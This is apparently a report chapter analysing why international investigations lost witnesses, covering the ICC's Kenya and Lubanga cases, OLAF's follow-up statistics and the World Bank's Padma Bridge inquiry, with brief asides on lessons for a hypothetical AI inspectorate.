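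The Court assesses the general security situation and the risk to each individual, according to the article *Witness Protection Measures at the ICC*. It then tries to keep anyone from noticing its contact with that person. A report to the Assembly of States Parties, which represents the Court's member states, calls prevention the best protection and describes training for people who meet witnesses. A careless meeting can expose someone who has not yet agreed to testify. Reviewers later found that somebody had been following the Prosecutor's staff in Kenya.

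Witnesses in some areas can also call an emergency hotline at any hour. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, explained in 2008 that a call alerts local partners, who can take the witness to a safe place.

In public, the ICC refers to a witness by a number such as P-0495, not by name, and redacts identifying details. Before trial, the Rome Statute also lets the Prosecutor withhold evidence if disclosing it would gravely endanger a witness, and give the defence a summary instead.

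Relocation is the last resort. It costs witnesses their homes and usually their jobs, and the Court can only send them to countries that have volunteered to take them. There are too few of these agreements, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Is enough being done to protect ICC witnesses?*

Protection weakens as a trial approaches and the defence learns witnesses' names. The defence needs the names early enough to investigate, and its questions can alert other people even if the lawyers behave properly. Witnesses also have to travel, and neighbours may notice their absence. For this reason, ICC (2022) guidance for one trial recommends keeping witnesses' time away from home as short as possible.

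### The two cases

The violence killed at least 1,100 people and drove as many as 650,000 from their homes, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2016). Officials counted at least 900 cases of sexual violence, but that is probably an undercount.

Kenya agreed to set up a special tribunal by November 2009 but did not. ICC judges authorised an investigation on 31 March 2010. Luis Moreno Ocampo, the Court's first Prosecutor, brought two cases, each against three people from one side of the 2007 political divide.

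| Accused | Role | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Uhuru Kenyatta | Deputy prime minister, later president | Prosecutor withdrew the charges in December 2014 |
| Francis Muthaura | Head of the public service | Prosecutor withdrew the charges in March 2013 |
| Hussein Ali | Former police commissioner | Judges declined to send the case to trial in January 2012 |
| William Ruto | Politician, later deputy president and then president | Judges ended the trial in April 2016 |
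| Joshua arap Sang | Radio journalist | Judges ended the trial in April 2016 |
| Henry Kosgey | Former industrialisation minister | Judges declined to send the case to trial in January 2012 |

Prosecutors dropped the case against Muthaura when they stopped believing the only witness who had directly implicated him, according to International Justice Monitor's *Experts Say OTP Did Not Follow the Evidence in Collapsed Kenya Cases* (2019).

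Fatou Bensouda, who succeeded Moreno Ocampo in 2012, withdrew the charges against Kenyatta after judges refused to delay his trial again. She did not think her evidence could prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Kenya had not supplied most of the records she wanted. In *Statement of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Fatou Bensouda*, Bensouda (2014) stressed that the withdrawal was not an acquittal and that new evidence could reopen the case.

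Ruto and Sang went on trial in September 2013 for murder, persecution and forcing people from their homes. The judges heard 30 prosecution witnesses, including two experts, over 157 trial days, according to the ICC's *Ruto and Sang case* (2016). The defence then argued that there was no case to answer, meaning the prosecution's evidence was too weak to require a reply.

### How the Prosecutor lost witnesses

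Bensouda (2016) reported that 17 people who had agreed to testify against Ruto and Sang later stopped cooperating. Human Rights Watch gives a slightly lower figure from the prosecution, at least 16 of the original 42 witnesses, or about two in five. It says most of them cited threats, intimidation or fear of reprisals.

Bensouda thanked farmers, doctors, journalists and aid workers who had told her staff what happened but were unwilling to testify in court. Prosecutors could use their accounts, like most tips, to guide the investigation but not to prove the case.

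Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji wrote in the ICC's *Decision on Defence Applications for Judgments of Acquittal* (2016) that as soon as the first witness testified, people trying to frustrate the trial published online what they believed were witnesses' identities. A wrong guess could endanger someone who had never spoken to the Court. Local politicians and community leaders also used public prayer rallies to call the witnesses liars.

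There was also evidence of an organised effort to bribe witnesses. The trial judges found improper interference with at least four, some of whom had helped to bribe or try to bribe others. This made the problem much harder to contain, because a corrupted witness may know other witnesses whom an outsider could not find.

Witnesses in the Kenyatta case also changed their accounts, and some key ones claimed they had lied about being at crucial meetings. Bensouda added that several people who might have had important evidence had died, though she did not say how, and that others were too frightened to testify.

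A witness who takes back a statement may have lied to investigators at first, perhaps in the hope of relocation, or lied later because someone paid or threatened them. Bensouda's figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they are based mostly on what departing witnesses told her staff.

### What happened to the earlier statements

When key witnesses in the Ruto and Sang case changed their accounts, the judges agreed to compel them to appear. Four of them recanted in court, and a fifth disappeared, according to Nation's *As Ruto savours victory, Bensouda's witnesses claim could tilt scale*.

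The Prosecutor then asked to use the statements all five had originally given investigators. A majority of the trial judges agreed in August 2015, relying on a rule about earlier testimony that member states had amended in November 2013, two months after the trial began. According to the American Society of International Law, the appeals judges excluded the statements in February 2016 because the trial judges had applied the amended rule retroactively and restricted the defence's right to cross-examine. The appeals judges did not overturn the finding that someone had systematically interfered with witnesses.

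The appeals judges were probably right, since it is unfair to loosen the rules of evidence halfway through someone's trial. But their ruling especially hurt the case against Sang, whom prosecutors accused of using his radio programme to encourage attacks, sometimes in coded language. The main evidence for what he had said was an earlier statement by Witness 789, who had since disowned it under oath. Prosecutors had no recording of any such broadcast and relied on people who claimed to have heard it. A recording would have let the judges hear the words whatever happened to the witnesses.

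### What the judges decided

The three judges disagreed about how the trial should end. Judge Robert Fremr thought the evidence was too weak for any reasonable court to convict and would have preferred to acquit. He found too little evidence that the accused had shared a plan to commit the crimes, and thought Ruto's alleged speeches were too far from the attacks in time and distance. Fremr accepted that the interference was disturbing but did not think it invalidated the trial.

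Eboe-Osuji agreed with this assessment of the evidence but wanted to declare a mistrial. He could not tell whether the case was weak because intimidation had kept better evidence from the prosecutors or because none existed. He also argued that an acquittal would reward whoever had interfered.

Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia dissented and would have let the trial continue. In her view, the case had not broken down, and a reasonable court that accepted the prosecution's evidence could convict.

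Judges Fremr and Eboe-Osuji compromised by dropping the charges against Ruto and Sang and releasing them from the case, but leaving open the possibility of a new prosecution. Fremr accepted this because the two men "did profit from the interference", even though nobody had shown that they were involved in it. The prosecution acknowledged that it had no evidence that either man had ordered or encouraged the interference.

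The decision neither convicted nor acquitted Ruto and Sang, who keep the presumption of innocence. It also left open whether the case would have succeeded if witnesses had been free to testify. Neither side appealed.

The Standard's *Experts* reports that nine experts who later reviewed the whole Court objected to the decision because a case should normally end for good when the accused has no case to answer. Their objection is fair, because the decision set no date after which Ruto and Sang would be safe from a new trial. But Eboe-Osuji's worry was also reasonable. If intimidation could produce a permanent acquittal, an accused person's supporters would have a strong reason to try it, even if nobody asked them to.

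In November 2023 the Prosecutor's office closed the investigation phase in Kenya, which makes a new trial at the ICC unlikely. The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, made the decision because Karim Khan, then the Prosecutor and previously Ruto's defence lawyer, had recused himself from all the Kenya cases.

### Prosecutions for interfering with witnesses

Article 70 of the Rome Statute lets the Court prosecute people who bribe or threaten witnesses. Judges issued warrants for Kenyans Walter Barasa in 2013 and Paul Gicheru and Philip Bett in 2015.

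Only Gicheru, a lawyer accused of corrupting witnesses, reached trial. He pleaded not guilty in February 2022. Eight prosecution witnesses testified over the following weeks, and the defence called none, according to the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Paul Gicheru*. The prosecution had also wanted to use the earlier testimony of another witness, P-0495. It argued in its request (ICC, 2021) that he could not testify because someone had improperly interfered with him too.

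Both sides made their closing statements in June 2022, but Gicheru died before the judges reached a verdict. The judges ended the case that October because the Court cannot try a dead person (ICC 2022). *Why the ICC's termination of proceedings against deceased Kenyan defendant Paul Gicheru*, an article in EJIL: Talk!, called for an independent inquiry into his death, followed by a full ICC investigation if there were signs of foul play. It also called for Karim Khan to give up strategic and budget decisions about Kenya, not just the cases themselves.

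Barasa and Bett have never appeared before the Court. It was still seeking both men in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *ICC Closes Kenya Case but Pursuing 2 Fugitives for Witness Tampering* (2025). None of the three prosecutions has led to a conviction, so they may have done little to deter anyone.

Sang's lawyer, Joseph Kigen-Katwa, had a different complaint about Article 70, which also covers false testimony. He said the defence offered the Prosecutor's office evidence that prosecution witnesses had lied in court, but the office refused to act and opposed the appointment of an outside prosecutor (Tollo, 2019, *Cover-up fears in the collapse of Kenya ICC cases*). An outside prosecutor would have been better, because an office that has relied on a witness has a reason not to charge that witness with lying.

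### Why the cases failed

Bensouda blamed a "perfect storm" of witness interference and politics for the end of the Ruto and Sang case, while defence lawyers blamed her office. Steven Kay, who represented Kenyatta, said the case against his client rested on hearsay, rumour and gossip, and on witnesses who prosecutors knew or should have known were liars. Kigen-Katwa called the investigations "shockingly poor" and pointed out that the trial judges had doubted the honesty of witnesses who did testify.

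Bensouda also commissioned three former staff of other international courts, Brenda Hollis, Robert Reid and Dior Fall, to examine her office's work. They found serious faults in addition to the interference. They concluded that Moreno Ocampo had chosen his targets first and that staff then tried to fit evidence to them. He set deadlines that had little to do with how ready the cases were, and the office delayed its investigations inside Kenya until after the hearings that confirmed the charges. Makokha (2019) recounts in *Experts throw Ocampo under the bus for collapse of Kenya cases* that a propaganda campaign had by then begun to turn Kenyans against the Court.

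The office also relied on one or a few insiders who claimed to know the accused's plans firsthand. Insiders may be the only people who heard an order, but they often have something to hide or gain, so their accounts need independent support. The Court made that support harder to establish by relocating some of them to the same places for long periods. They could have compared stories there, and the defence could argue that they had, even if each was telling the truth.

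Thin evidence and intimidation make each other worse. If each witness has a 40% chance of dropping out, roughly the rate in the Ruto and Sang case, a charge that depends on one insider has a 60% chance of keeping its evidence. If any one of three insiders could support the charge, the chance rises to about 94%. This assumes the witnesses drop out independently, which is optimistic when the same people are threatening all of them. Documents and recordings would help even more. An AI inspectorate that copied a developer's logs early would be in a better position than one that needed an engineer to stay willing to testify for years.

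The reviewers thought it "very possible" that the case against Ruto would have succeeded without the interference, but much less likely that the other cases would have. This seems plausible for Muthaura, whose case depended on a single discredited witness. Ruto's case is harder to judge because Fremr's criticisms of the evidence were substantial, but he was assessing only what remained after the Prosecutor had lost many witnesses.

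The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewers interviewed 30 current and former Court staff, but not Moreno Ocampo, the defence lawyers Kay and Kigen-Katwa, or Fergal Gaynor, who represented victims in the Kenyatta case and had offered to take part. Staff who stayed on under Bensouda had some reason to blame Moreno Ocampo, her predecessor. He replied to the review that his investigators and prosecutors had suggested the targets, and that the reviewers should have paid more attention to the Kenyan authorities' interference with witnesses.

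The reviewers also blamed "the suspects/accused" for the campaign against witnesses, which goes further than the judges' findings about Ruto and Sang. Bensouda published only a five-page summary, in November 2019, and kept the other 90 pages confidential, so outsiders cannot check the reviewers' evidence for this accusation. No court has convicted any of the six of interfering with witnesses.

Even so, the review makes a persuasive case that the office had clear warnings of interference but delayed a full Article 70 investigation until it was too late to save the cases. Anton Steynberg, who led the prosecution of Ruto and Sang, later said that the office now tries to be as close as possible to ready for trial before an arrest, according to Nation's *How Kenya cases forced ICC back to the drawing board*. This should help witnesses as well as prosecutors, because investigators can look for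 independent evidence before the accused learn who is testifying.

Bensouda said her office had already made most of the changes the reviewers recommended. But she rejected their advice on opening investigations into witness interference, because the office could not afford one in every situation. She suggested asking the states concerned to investigate instead. This may work where a government wants the trial to succeed, but in Kenya after 2013 it would have meant asking a government led by two of the accused.

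Nine experts reviewed the whole Court in 2020 and made 384 recommendations, but nothing in their report dealt with the safe participation of witnesses, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *ICC Witness Protection Programme* (2020).

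## Intermediaries and unreliable witnesses in the ICC's Lubanga case

In Kenya, somebody followed the ICC Prosecutor's staff, which put everyone they met at risk. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Prosecutor's office tried to keep its contacts hidden by using intermediaries, local people who found and contacted witnesses and brought them to interviews. This made the meetings less conspicuous, but judges later concluded that three of the intermediaries might have persuaded witnesses to lie.

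Thomas Lubanga was president of the Union of Congolese Patriots (UPC), a militia in the Ituri region of eastern Congo. Prosecutors accused him of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight in 2002 and 2003. His trial was the ICC's first, and the judges halted the case twice before convicting him in March 2012.

### Why investigators needed intermediaries

When Bernard Lavigne, a French magistrate and former police detective, arrived in June 2004 to lead the investigation, only two people were working on it. He built a team of about 12. According to the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), he heard shooting every evening on his first visit to Bunia, Ituri's main town. Armed groups had set up roadblocks on the routes out of town, and bullets hit one investigator's vehicle even though UN armoured vehicles were escorting it.

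Investigators could not visit villages to look for witnesses. Meeting them in Bunia was risky too, because people there assumed any foreigner worked for the Court. Witnesses mainly feared that their own relatives or neighbours would find out. The Court had no fully working field office until 2006 and the UN refused to lend it rooms, so investigators used churches, schools and rented houses.

Local human rights activists could talk to villagers without surprising anyone. They also knew the area far better than the investigators, who typically stayed ten days. Language was also a weak point, and one witness later blamed an interpreter for a contradiction in his statement.

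The ICC prosecutor's office had no application process for intermediaries, and two or three activists became intermediaries simply because they were quick to offer names. The office paid most intermediaries only their expenses, though three eventually received contracts.

### How much the intermediaries controlled

The office tried to limit what intermediaries could do. Intermediaries were not supposed to know the aims of the investigation or attend interviews, and prosecution staff decided which witnesses to interview at length. But many intermediaries followed the Court's work online. Lavigne thought that one, whom the Court calls Intermediary 143, knew the team was looking for children who had been under 15.

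Intermediary 143 also supplied birth certificates for four witnesses he had introduced, so the investigators were relying on one man both to find the witnesses and to help prove their ages. The certificates were also weak evidence, since a lawyer for some of the victims told the judges that people in Ituri could get identity papers containing whatever details they wanted.

Investigators made few checks of their own. According to the ICC (2012), they rarely spoke to the children's families and did not visit their schools, because they feared word would reach the militias. At the start, Lavigne and some colleagues wanted a forensic expert to estimate the children's ages, but senior staff thought the children's own statements were enough. The prosecution later used X-rays of bones and teeth, which gave only rough ages.

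Lavigne also believed Congo's electoral records did not cover the children, but the defence found four of the children in those records. One was born in 1986 according to the records, 1990 according to his birth certificate, and 1987 according to his testimony.

Some people had an obvious reason to lie. People in Bunia learned that the Court might relocate threatened witnesses, and some saw this as a way to get free housing.

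### What the judges found about the intermediaries

The judges examined four intermediaries in detail.

| Intermediary | Background | The judges' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | Human rights activist under contract from June 2005 to 2010 | A real possibility that he corrupted the evidence of four witnesses |
| 316 | Member of Congo's intelligence service who worked for the prosecution from 2005 to 2008 | Strong reasons to believe he persuaded witnesses to lie |
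| 321 | Introduced children to the prosecution and also assisted a victims' organisation | A real possibility that he encouraged and helped witnesses to lie |
| 31 | Worked with child soldiers and other vulnerable children in Bunia, and testified himself | Too little evidence that he influenced anyone's testimony |

The Habari Network's *Former DRC militia leader found guilty of war crimes by ICC* (2012) quotes the presiding judge, Adrian Fulford, as saying that three intermediaries had persuaded, encouraged or assisted witnesses to lie. The written judgment is worded more cautiously, and none of the three was on trial. The judges referred their findings to the Prosecutor's office for a possible investigation and told it to avoid a conflict of interest, since it had used all three men.

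The evidence against Intermediary 316 was the most detailed. In June 2009 a prosecution witness began his testimony by saying that 316 had told him to change his name and tell investigators a false story. He later added that 316 had told him to say his parents were dead, so that nobody would look into his family.

A defence witness, D-0016, said he had falsely told investigators that he was a soldier. He and Intermediary 316 had rehearsed on the way to the interviews in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, and then met before and after each day's questioning. D-0016 brought a notebook of place names. The judges were wary of him because he had lied for money before, but they believed his account because other evidence supported it.

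Nicolas Sebire, the lead investigator, was unimpressed by D-0016 but did not suspect coaching. He found it hard to imagine that anyone could memorise a false story and repeat it consistently over several days. Daily rehearsals would make this much easier, so keeping an intermediary out of the interview room achieves little if he can rehearse the story with the witness at the hotel.

Years before the trial, the office had been warned about Intermediary 316. He reported that Congolese officials had questioned and frightened three children who might testify, but investigators found this was false. In February 2006 they decided to stop using him to make first contact with former child soldiers. Another report that month raised doubts about both 316 and Intermediary 143, whom investigators had asked to check 316's story, but managers kept both men.

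Lavigne understandably did not want to lose 316 over one incident, because 316 knew things about the militias that the team could not easily learn elsewhere. But the office could have taken his information without letting him handle witnesses. The judges drew the same distinction, accepting that people with close government ties could provide intelligence but not that they should join the prosecution team. Congo's government had asked the Court to investigate, and it may well have been hostile to Lubanga.

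### The nine witnesses and the conviction

The judges refused to rely on the accounts of nine witnesses whom the prosecution had presented as former UPC child soldiers. Some of the nine may have described real experiences but lied about their age, their dates of service or the group they had joined. The prosecution was required to prove these details beyond reasonable doubt and failed to do so. The judges did not find that all nine were liars or that none had fought.

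One of the nine had written place names on his jeans before his interview and told the court he had done it for pleasure. He contradicted himself about whether he had joined voluntarily and when his mother had died. A relative testified that the witness had never been a soldier. Another said under oath that he had received rewards and instructions about what to say. The prosecution attributed this claim to anger.

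The judges considered whether trauma could explain the contradictions, but still found the nine witnesses unreliable on the points that mattered. A majority also withdrew the right of five of these witnesses to take part in the case as victims. If any of the five really had been a child soldier, he may have lost that right partly because of what an intermediary did.

Lubanga's conviction rested on other evidence. One important witness was P-0038, a former UPC soldier who had been over 15 when he joined. Intermediary 316 had introduced him too, but P-0038 said that 316 never told him what to say. An investigator had also warned him not to talk to 316 about his interviews. The judges found P-0038 truthful, so they did not reject every witness whom a suspect intermediary had introduced.

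The judges also relied on videos. According to the Habari Network, one showed Lubanga speaking to recruits, some of them children, at a training camp. The judges still had to decide how old the children in the videos were.

Lubanga was convicted on one count of conscripting, enlisting and using child soldiers (Cole and Askin, 2012, *Thomas Lubanga*). The defence objected in its appeal (ICC, 2012) that the judges had convicted him after setting aside the evidence of every witness presented as a former child soldier. This is a reasonable worry, but the crime can be proved without a victim's testimony. The appeals judges upheld the conviction by a majority, with Judge Anita Ušacka dissenting (ICC, *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction*).

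### The 2008 halt over confidential documents

The first halt came before the trial began. Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute lets the Prosecutor promise to keep information confidential if the provider supplies it only to help generate new evidence. For example, a UN field report might lead investigators to a village where they could find new witnesses. The Prosecutor made dozens of these agreements early in the investigation, according to Opinio Juris' *The ICC Stays Lubanga's Prosecution* (2008).

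Around 200 of the documents the Prosecutor collected might have helped Lubanga's defence. He had a duty to disclose such evidence, but he had promised the providers that he would not. The UN refused to lift confidentiality on 156 of the documents, according to *ICC unable to open its first trial* (2008). Even the judges could not read them, so they could not tell whether a trial without the documents would be fair. On 13 June 2008 they halted the case indefinitely.

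According to African Arguments' *Thoughts on ICC-UN Cooperation*, this left the Prosecutor to choose between breaking his agreements with the UN and keeping them at the risk of Lubanga going free without a trial. The UN wanted neither outcome, but it had its own reasons for caution, probably including the safety of staff who still worked near the militias.

The judges refused to lift the halt later that year, partly because the prosecution had not dealt properly with the documents from non-governmental organisations, according to International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga case*. The appeals judges then confirmed that the trial judges could lift the halt if the obstacles disappeared. The providers eventually let the judges read the material, and the trial began in 2009.

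The Prosecutor could have avoided much of this by promising at the start only to withhold a document from the public, and from the defence where the law allowed, while reserving the right to show it to the judges. Some providers would have refused these terms, but all of them would have known the risk before deciding whether to hand anything over.

### The 2010 halt over an intermediary's name

In May 2010 the judges ordered the prosecution to tell the defence, in confidence, who Intermediary 143 was. The defence could then investigate his contacts with witnesses. Prosecutors argued that disclosure would endanger him unless protective measures were in place first, but the judges decided that the defence team could learn his name without putting him at risk, according to International Justice Monitor.

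The prosecution still refused to disclose the name, and on 8 July the judges halted the trial. According to Human Rights Watch, they did so because the defence could not properly cross-examine another intermediary, who was then testifying, without the name, and because they considered the repeated refusal to obey their orders an abuse of the Court's process. International Justice Monitor (2010) reported that the judges planned to send a formal warning to Moreno Ocampo, then the Prosecutor, and his deputy, Bensouda.

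According to *New Twists in Lubanga Trial* (Hayes, 2010), prosecutors offered to give the defence intermediary 143's name on 13 September, after a different group of ICC judges had ordered full protection for the intermediary. In October the appeals judges ruled that the prosecution had been bound to obey the trial judges' orders, but that the trial judges should have tried sanctions against the prosecutors before halting the trial.

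In December 2010 the defence asked the judges to halt the case permanently because of the intermediaries' conduct. The judges refused in March 2011. They thought ending the case would be disproportionate, since they could assess the intermediaries' influence when they weighed the evidence.

The prosecution had good reason to worry about Intermediary 143's safety, but it was wrong to give itself the final say on disclosing his name. It had an interest in protecting its own case as well as the man, and his conduct turned out to be among those most in need of scrutiny. With his name, the defence could investigate what connected several of the doubtful witnesses.

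In an administrative case, the World Bank's investigators can drop a witness who refuses to let the accused learn their name. The ICC would have found it much harder to do without intermediary 143, because he had introduced five trial witnesses. A promise of secrecy to an intermediary can therefore limit what a court learns about every witness he introduces.

### The guidelines on intermediaries

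The Court adopted guidelines on intermediaries in March 2014, according to the *Court's Progress Report on Working Group on Intermediaries* (ICC, 2015). This was two years after the judgment and nearly ten years after Lavigne's team began using intermediaries. The guidelines cover how the Court should select, supervise, reimburse and protect intermediaries, and come with a code of conduct and a model contract. Member states also invited the Court to monitor the use of intermediaries through a working group, to protect the rights of the accused and the integrity of its cases.

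There appears to be no published evidence that the guidelines have made testimony more reliable. The Court could report how many trial witnesses first came through an intermediary and how often judges rejected those witnesses' evidence. A pattern of rejections could be a reason to question the guidelines, though a few would not prove that they had failed.

Contracts alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Intermediary 143 worked under contract for about five years, and 316 had one for several months. A signed contract can also endanger intermediaries, because it proves that they work for the Court. Lavigne told the judges that he had not wanted formality to come before safety.

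### Checks when investigators rely on a go-between

The most useful change would be to divide the work so that the person who finds a witness does not also collect the witness's documents, arrange the journey or stay nearby during the interviews. Someone else could accompany the witness, and the interviewer could ask the witness early on who had discussed the testimony with them. This would cost more and let more people know about the witness, so an office with only a few trusted local contacts may not always manage it.

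Corroboration has to come from outside the intermediary's network. Sebire thought he had confirmed one witness's identity when a man in another city used the same name, but the name was false. Sebire had found that man through Intermediary 316, who had also introduced the witness.

Several witnesses who agree can be similarly misleading. Suppose each of four witnesses has a 20% chance of giving a false account. If they are independent, the chance that all four accounts are false is only 0.16%. But if one intermediary found all four, and there is a 10% chance that he coached them all to lie, the chance rises to about 10%. (These figures are invented.)

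An AI inspectorate could make this mistake if a campaign group introduced four engineers who all said their employer had concealed a training run. The inspectorate would learn more from records the group had never handled than from a fifth engineer introduced by the same group.

An office also needs a record of who introduced each witness, who travelled with them and who paid. The prosecution's records helped to expose 316. He denied arranging transport for witnesses, but he had signed a $30 receipt for transporting and communicating with three of them. Another receipt showed that he had claimed expenses for staying in Kampala when the interviews took place there.

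Other records were missing or came too late. D-0016 said that Intermediary 316 had forged a threatening letter to help him leave Bunia, but the prosecution could not find the original or say whether it had ever had it. In 2007, a prosecution employee met 11 children through Intermediary 321, eight of whom were not on the list the office had sent. He noticed discrepancies between the lists but went ahead after his superiors sent him a revised one.

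A complete contact record would be dangerous if a militia obtained it. The prosecution used a code for intermediary 316 on its receipts, and an office could do the same for witnesses and keep their real names in a separate file that few people can open.

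## Dependence on governments after a report is received

Investigators who have found good witnesses may still need bank records, a search warrant, an arrest or a court order for repayment. Usually only a government can supply these. It may be slow or uninterested, or its own officials may be the suspects.

### Where each body needs a state

| Step | OLAF | World Bank, Global Fund and UN OIOS | ICC Prosecutor |
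|---|---|---|---|
| Entering premises | Free access inside EU institutions; national help if a firm refuses | Contracts or staff rules give some access; the host country controls the rest | Usually needs the state's agreement |
| Bank, tax and phone records | National authorities hold most of them | Contractors must show their own books and UN staff their work records; states control most other records | States must supply them under the Rome Statute |
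| Searching a home | National police | National police | National police |
| Arrest | National police | National police | National police |
| Prosecution | National prosecutors or the European Public Prosecutor's Office | National prosecutors | The Prosecutor, before the ICC's judges |
| Recovering money | EU bodies and national authorities | Contract claims and settlements, or deductions from UN pay; otherwise national courts | States freeze and seize assets |

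Even an administrative finding can require help from several governments. In 2025 Polish customs officers told OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, about used vehicles that exporters had declared for Türkiye but that seemed to be going to Russia, in breach of EU sanctions. OLAF found a wider scheme with declared importers in countries such as Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan. Only those countries' authorities could confirm that 766 vehicles had never arrived. OLAF then traced the vehicles to Russia, and three EU member states opened criminal investigations.

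All of those governments were willing to help, but a government may be less willing when its own officials are implicated. Suppose a ministry engineer had signed for gravel that the road builder never delivered, in return for a share of the money. The World Bank's investigators could seek the company's debarment, but they would have to refer the engineer to prosecutors in his own country, who may answer to the same minister as he does. The government would also learn from the referral that somebody had talked.

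The UN has a similar problem with peacekeepers. It can dismiss a civilian employee, but only a state can prosecute them, and the UN may first have to waive their immunity. Soldiers on UN missions remain under the criminal jurisdiction of their own country. If that country chooses not to prosecute, the UN can do little more than send the soldier home.

### What member states did with OLAF's recommendations

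OLAF makes a judicial recommendation when it wants national authorities to consider criminal proceedings. It made 145 of these recommendations between 2021 and 2025. National authorities took decisions on 73 of them, and 27 of those decisions led to an indictment (37% of the decisions and 19% of all the recommendations).

There was still no decision on the other 72 recommendations. OLAF made 11 recommendations in 2025, so at least 61 of the 72 dated from 2024 or earlier. Delay can ruin a criminal case, because witnesses forget, companies dissolve and legal time limits expire.

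A decision not to prosecute may be reasonable. For example, evidence that a company received money it was not entitled to may not prove that anyone meant to steal it. But a prosecutor may also drop a case to protect a friend, and OLAF's totals count both kinds of decision together.

OLAF carried out 42 checks in Bulgaria over the five years, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Brings No Charges on EU Anti-Fraud Office Recommendations Since 2021* (2026). National authorities discontinued all five of the cases they decided, and one more was pending. Five cases are too few to prove that prosecutors were shielding anyone. If each case had a 37% chance of an indictment, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of the five led to one. The record is still a reason to ask Bulgarian prosecutors to explain their decisions.

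Since 2021 OLAF has also been able to report crimes to the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which does not need a national prosecutor's permission to open a case. OLAF sent it 93 reports in 2025, and 59% of them led to an investigation. That rate can't be compared directly with the 37% above, because opening an investigation requires much less evidence than an indictment does. The EPPO still relies on national police and brings its cases in national courts. Denmark, Hungary and Ireland have not joined the EPPO, so OLAF still sends judicial recommendations to their authorities.

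EU institutions can be slow too, and national politics cannot explain delays inside the Commission. OLAF made 107 disciplinary recommendations over the same five years, and the responsible authorities had decided 65 cases. It also made 271 administrative recommendations, such as excluding a firm from future funding, and sent 254 of them to the European Commission and its agencies. The recipients had decided only 147, and had at least partly carried out about 45% of those.

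### Getting the money back

OLAF has a better record with money, though recovery is slow. It recommended recovering €8.3 billion between 2016 and 2025, and authorities had recovered €5.9 billion of it, or 71%. On average, they are still working on 55% of its financial recommendations after five years and 32% after ten. Some companies go bankrupt or disappear, and some debts would cost more to collect than they are worth.

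Recommendations may also fail because nobody follows them up. The European Court of Auditors has urged the Commission to measure how much money returns to the EU budget after OLAF and EPPO investigations, including after criminal judgments in national courts. In 2025 the Commission and OLAF began using a "Monitoring Forum" to identify recoveries that are at risk because a recipient has delayed or done nothing.

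The EU has more leverage in customs fraud cases because it can sometimes recover evaded duties from a member state's budget. In 2017 OLAF reported that British customs had let importers declare implausibly low values for Chinese clothes and shoes. The Commission took the United Kingdom to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against the UK in 2022, and the UK finished paying more than €2 billion in early 2023. This case probably accounts for a good part of the €5.9 billion.

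The British government had failed to stop the fraud and had little reason to pursue the matter itself. The EU still got its money because a court with jurisdiction over Britain could enforce the debt, but this would not have helped the EU put a British customs officer on trial.

### The Padma Bridge: from emails to wiretaps

The World Bank had no such court when it suspected bribery over the Padma Bridge in Bangladesh, a $2.9 billion project it was helping to finance. According to a summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016), the bank's investigative unit, INT, looked into allegations that representatives of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, planned to bribe officials for a contract to supervise the bridge's construction.

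The first information came in emails from several tipsters. INT wrote a report and shared some of its material with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The police used this material to get permission to tap phones, as Mondaq's *Corruption crosses borders and anti-corruption efforts require cooperation* recounts. INT has no power to tap phones itself, so it made sense to involve the police.

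Canadian prosecutors charged several people with planning to bribe foreign officials. By 2016 the defendants were three former SNC-Lavalin employees and a man described as a Bangladeshi official's representative, according to CTV News' *World Bank won't have to hand over documents in Canadian corruption case*.

The bank also needed Bangladesh to investigate its own officials. It asked the government to put the suspects on leave and to let an outside panel review the work of the country's Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2012 the bank decided that the government's response was inadequate and cancelled a $1.2 billion loan. It revived the loan that September after the government promised to do more.

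Luis Moreno Ocampo, who had just left the ICC, led the panel. It concluded that the commission's inquiry was not full and fair, because the commission had left a former minister off its list of suspects. By then Bangladesh had withdrawn its request for the money. The commission dropped its case in 2014, and Bangladesh paid for the bridge itself and opened it in 2022. The threat to withhold a loan did not produce an investigation that the bank trusted, at least partly because the government could manage without the loan.

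The bank had more control over the company. In April 2013 SNC-Lavalin's main subsidiary accepted a ten-year debarment in a settlement that covered Padma and a project in Cambodia. The bank did not need a Canadian conviction or Bangladesh's help to reach this settlement.

### The dispute over INT's files

The defendants wanted to show that the police should never have received permission for the wiretaps. They asked for INT's records and for testimony from its investigators. In 2014 the trial judge, Ian Nordheimer, ordered the bank to produce documents so that he could review them. The bank refused. Its founding treaty gives it immunities that protect its archives and staff.

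The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously sided with the bank in April 2016. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the ruling covered both INT's records and its personnel. The court gave two main reasons, summarised in Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity*:

- The bank had not given up its immunity by voluntarily sharing some documents with the police. It would have had to waive it expressly.
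- The records were unlikely to help the defendants challenge the wiretaps. A court hearing such a challenge asks what the police officer knew or should have known when he applied, not whether the allegations were true. INT's other files might have helped to answer the second question but not the first.

The ruling was good for people who report to INT. If the bank had lost, it could have protected its files from foreign courts only by telling the police less. The Daily Star's *Padma bridge case* reports that observers had followed the dispute because it could affect whistleblower protection. Canada's government supported the bank.

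The ruling was worse for the accused. Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) warns that people charged after a World Bank investigation are unlikely to see its details, which could make an unfair investigation hard to challenge. The bank can give the police only the evidence that points to guilt. It could reduce this danger by voluntarily letting a judge read the file in private, as the UN and other information providers eventually did in the Lubanga case.

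### What was wrong with the tips

The bank kept its files, but the prosecution failed. In January 2017 Nordheimer ruled that the police had not had enough evidence to justify the wiretaps. He described the information in their applications as "speculation, gossip and rumour".

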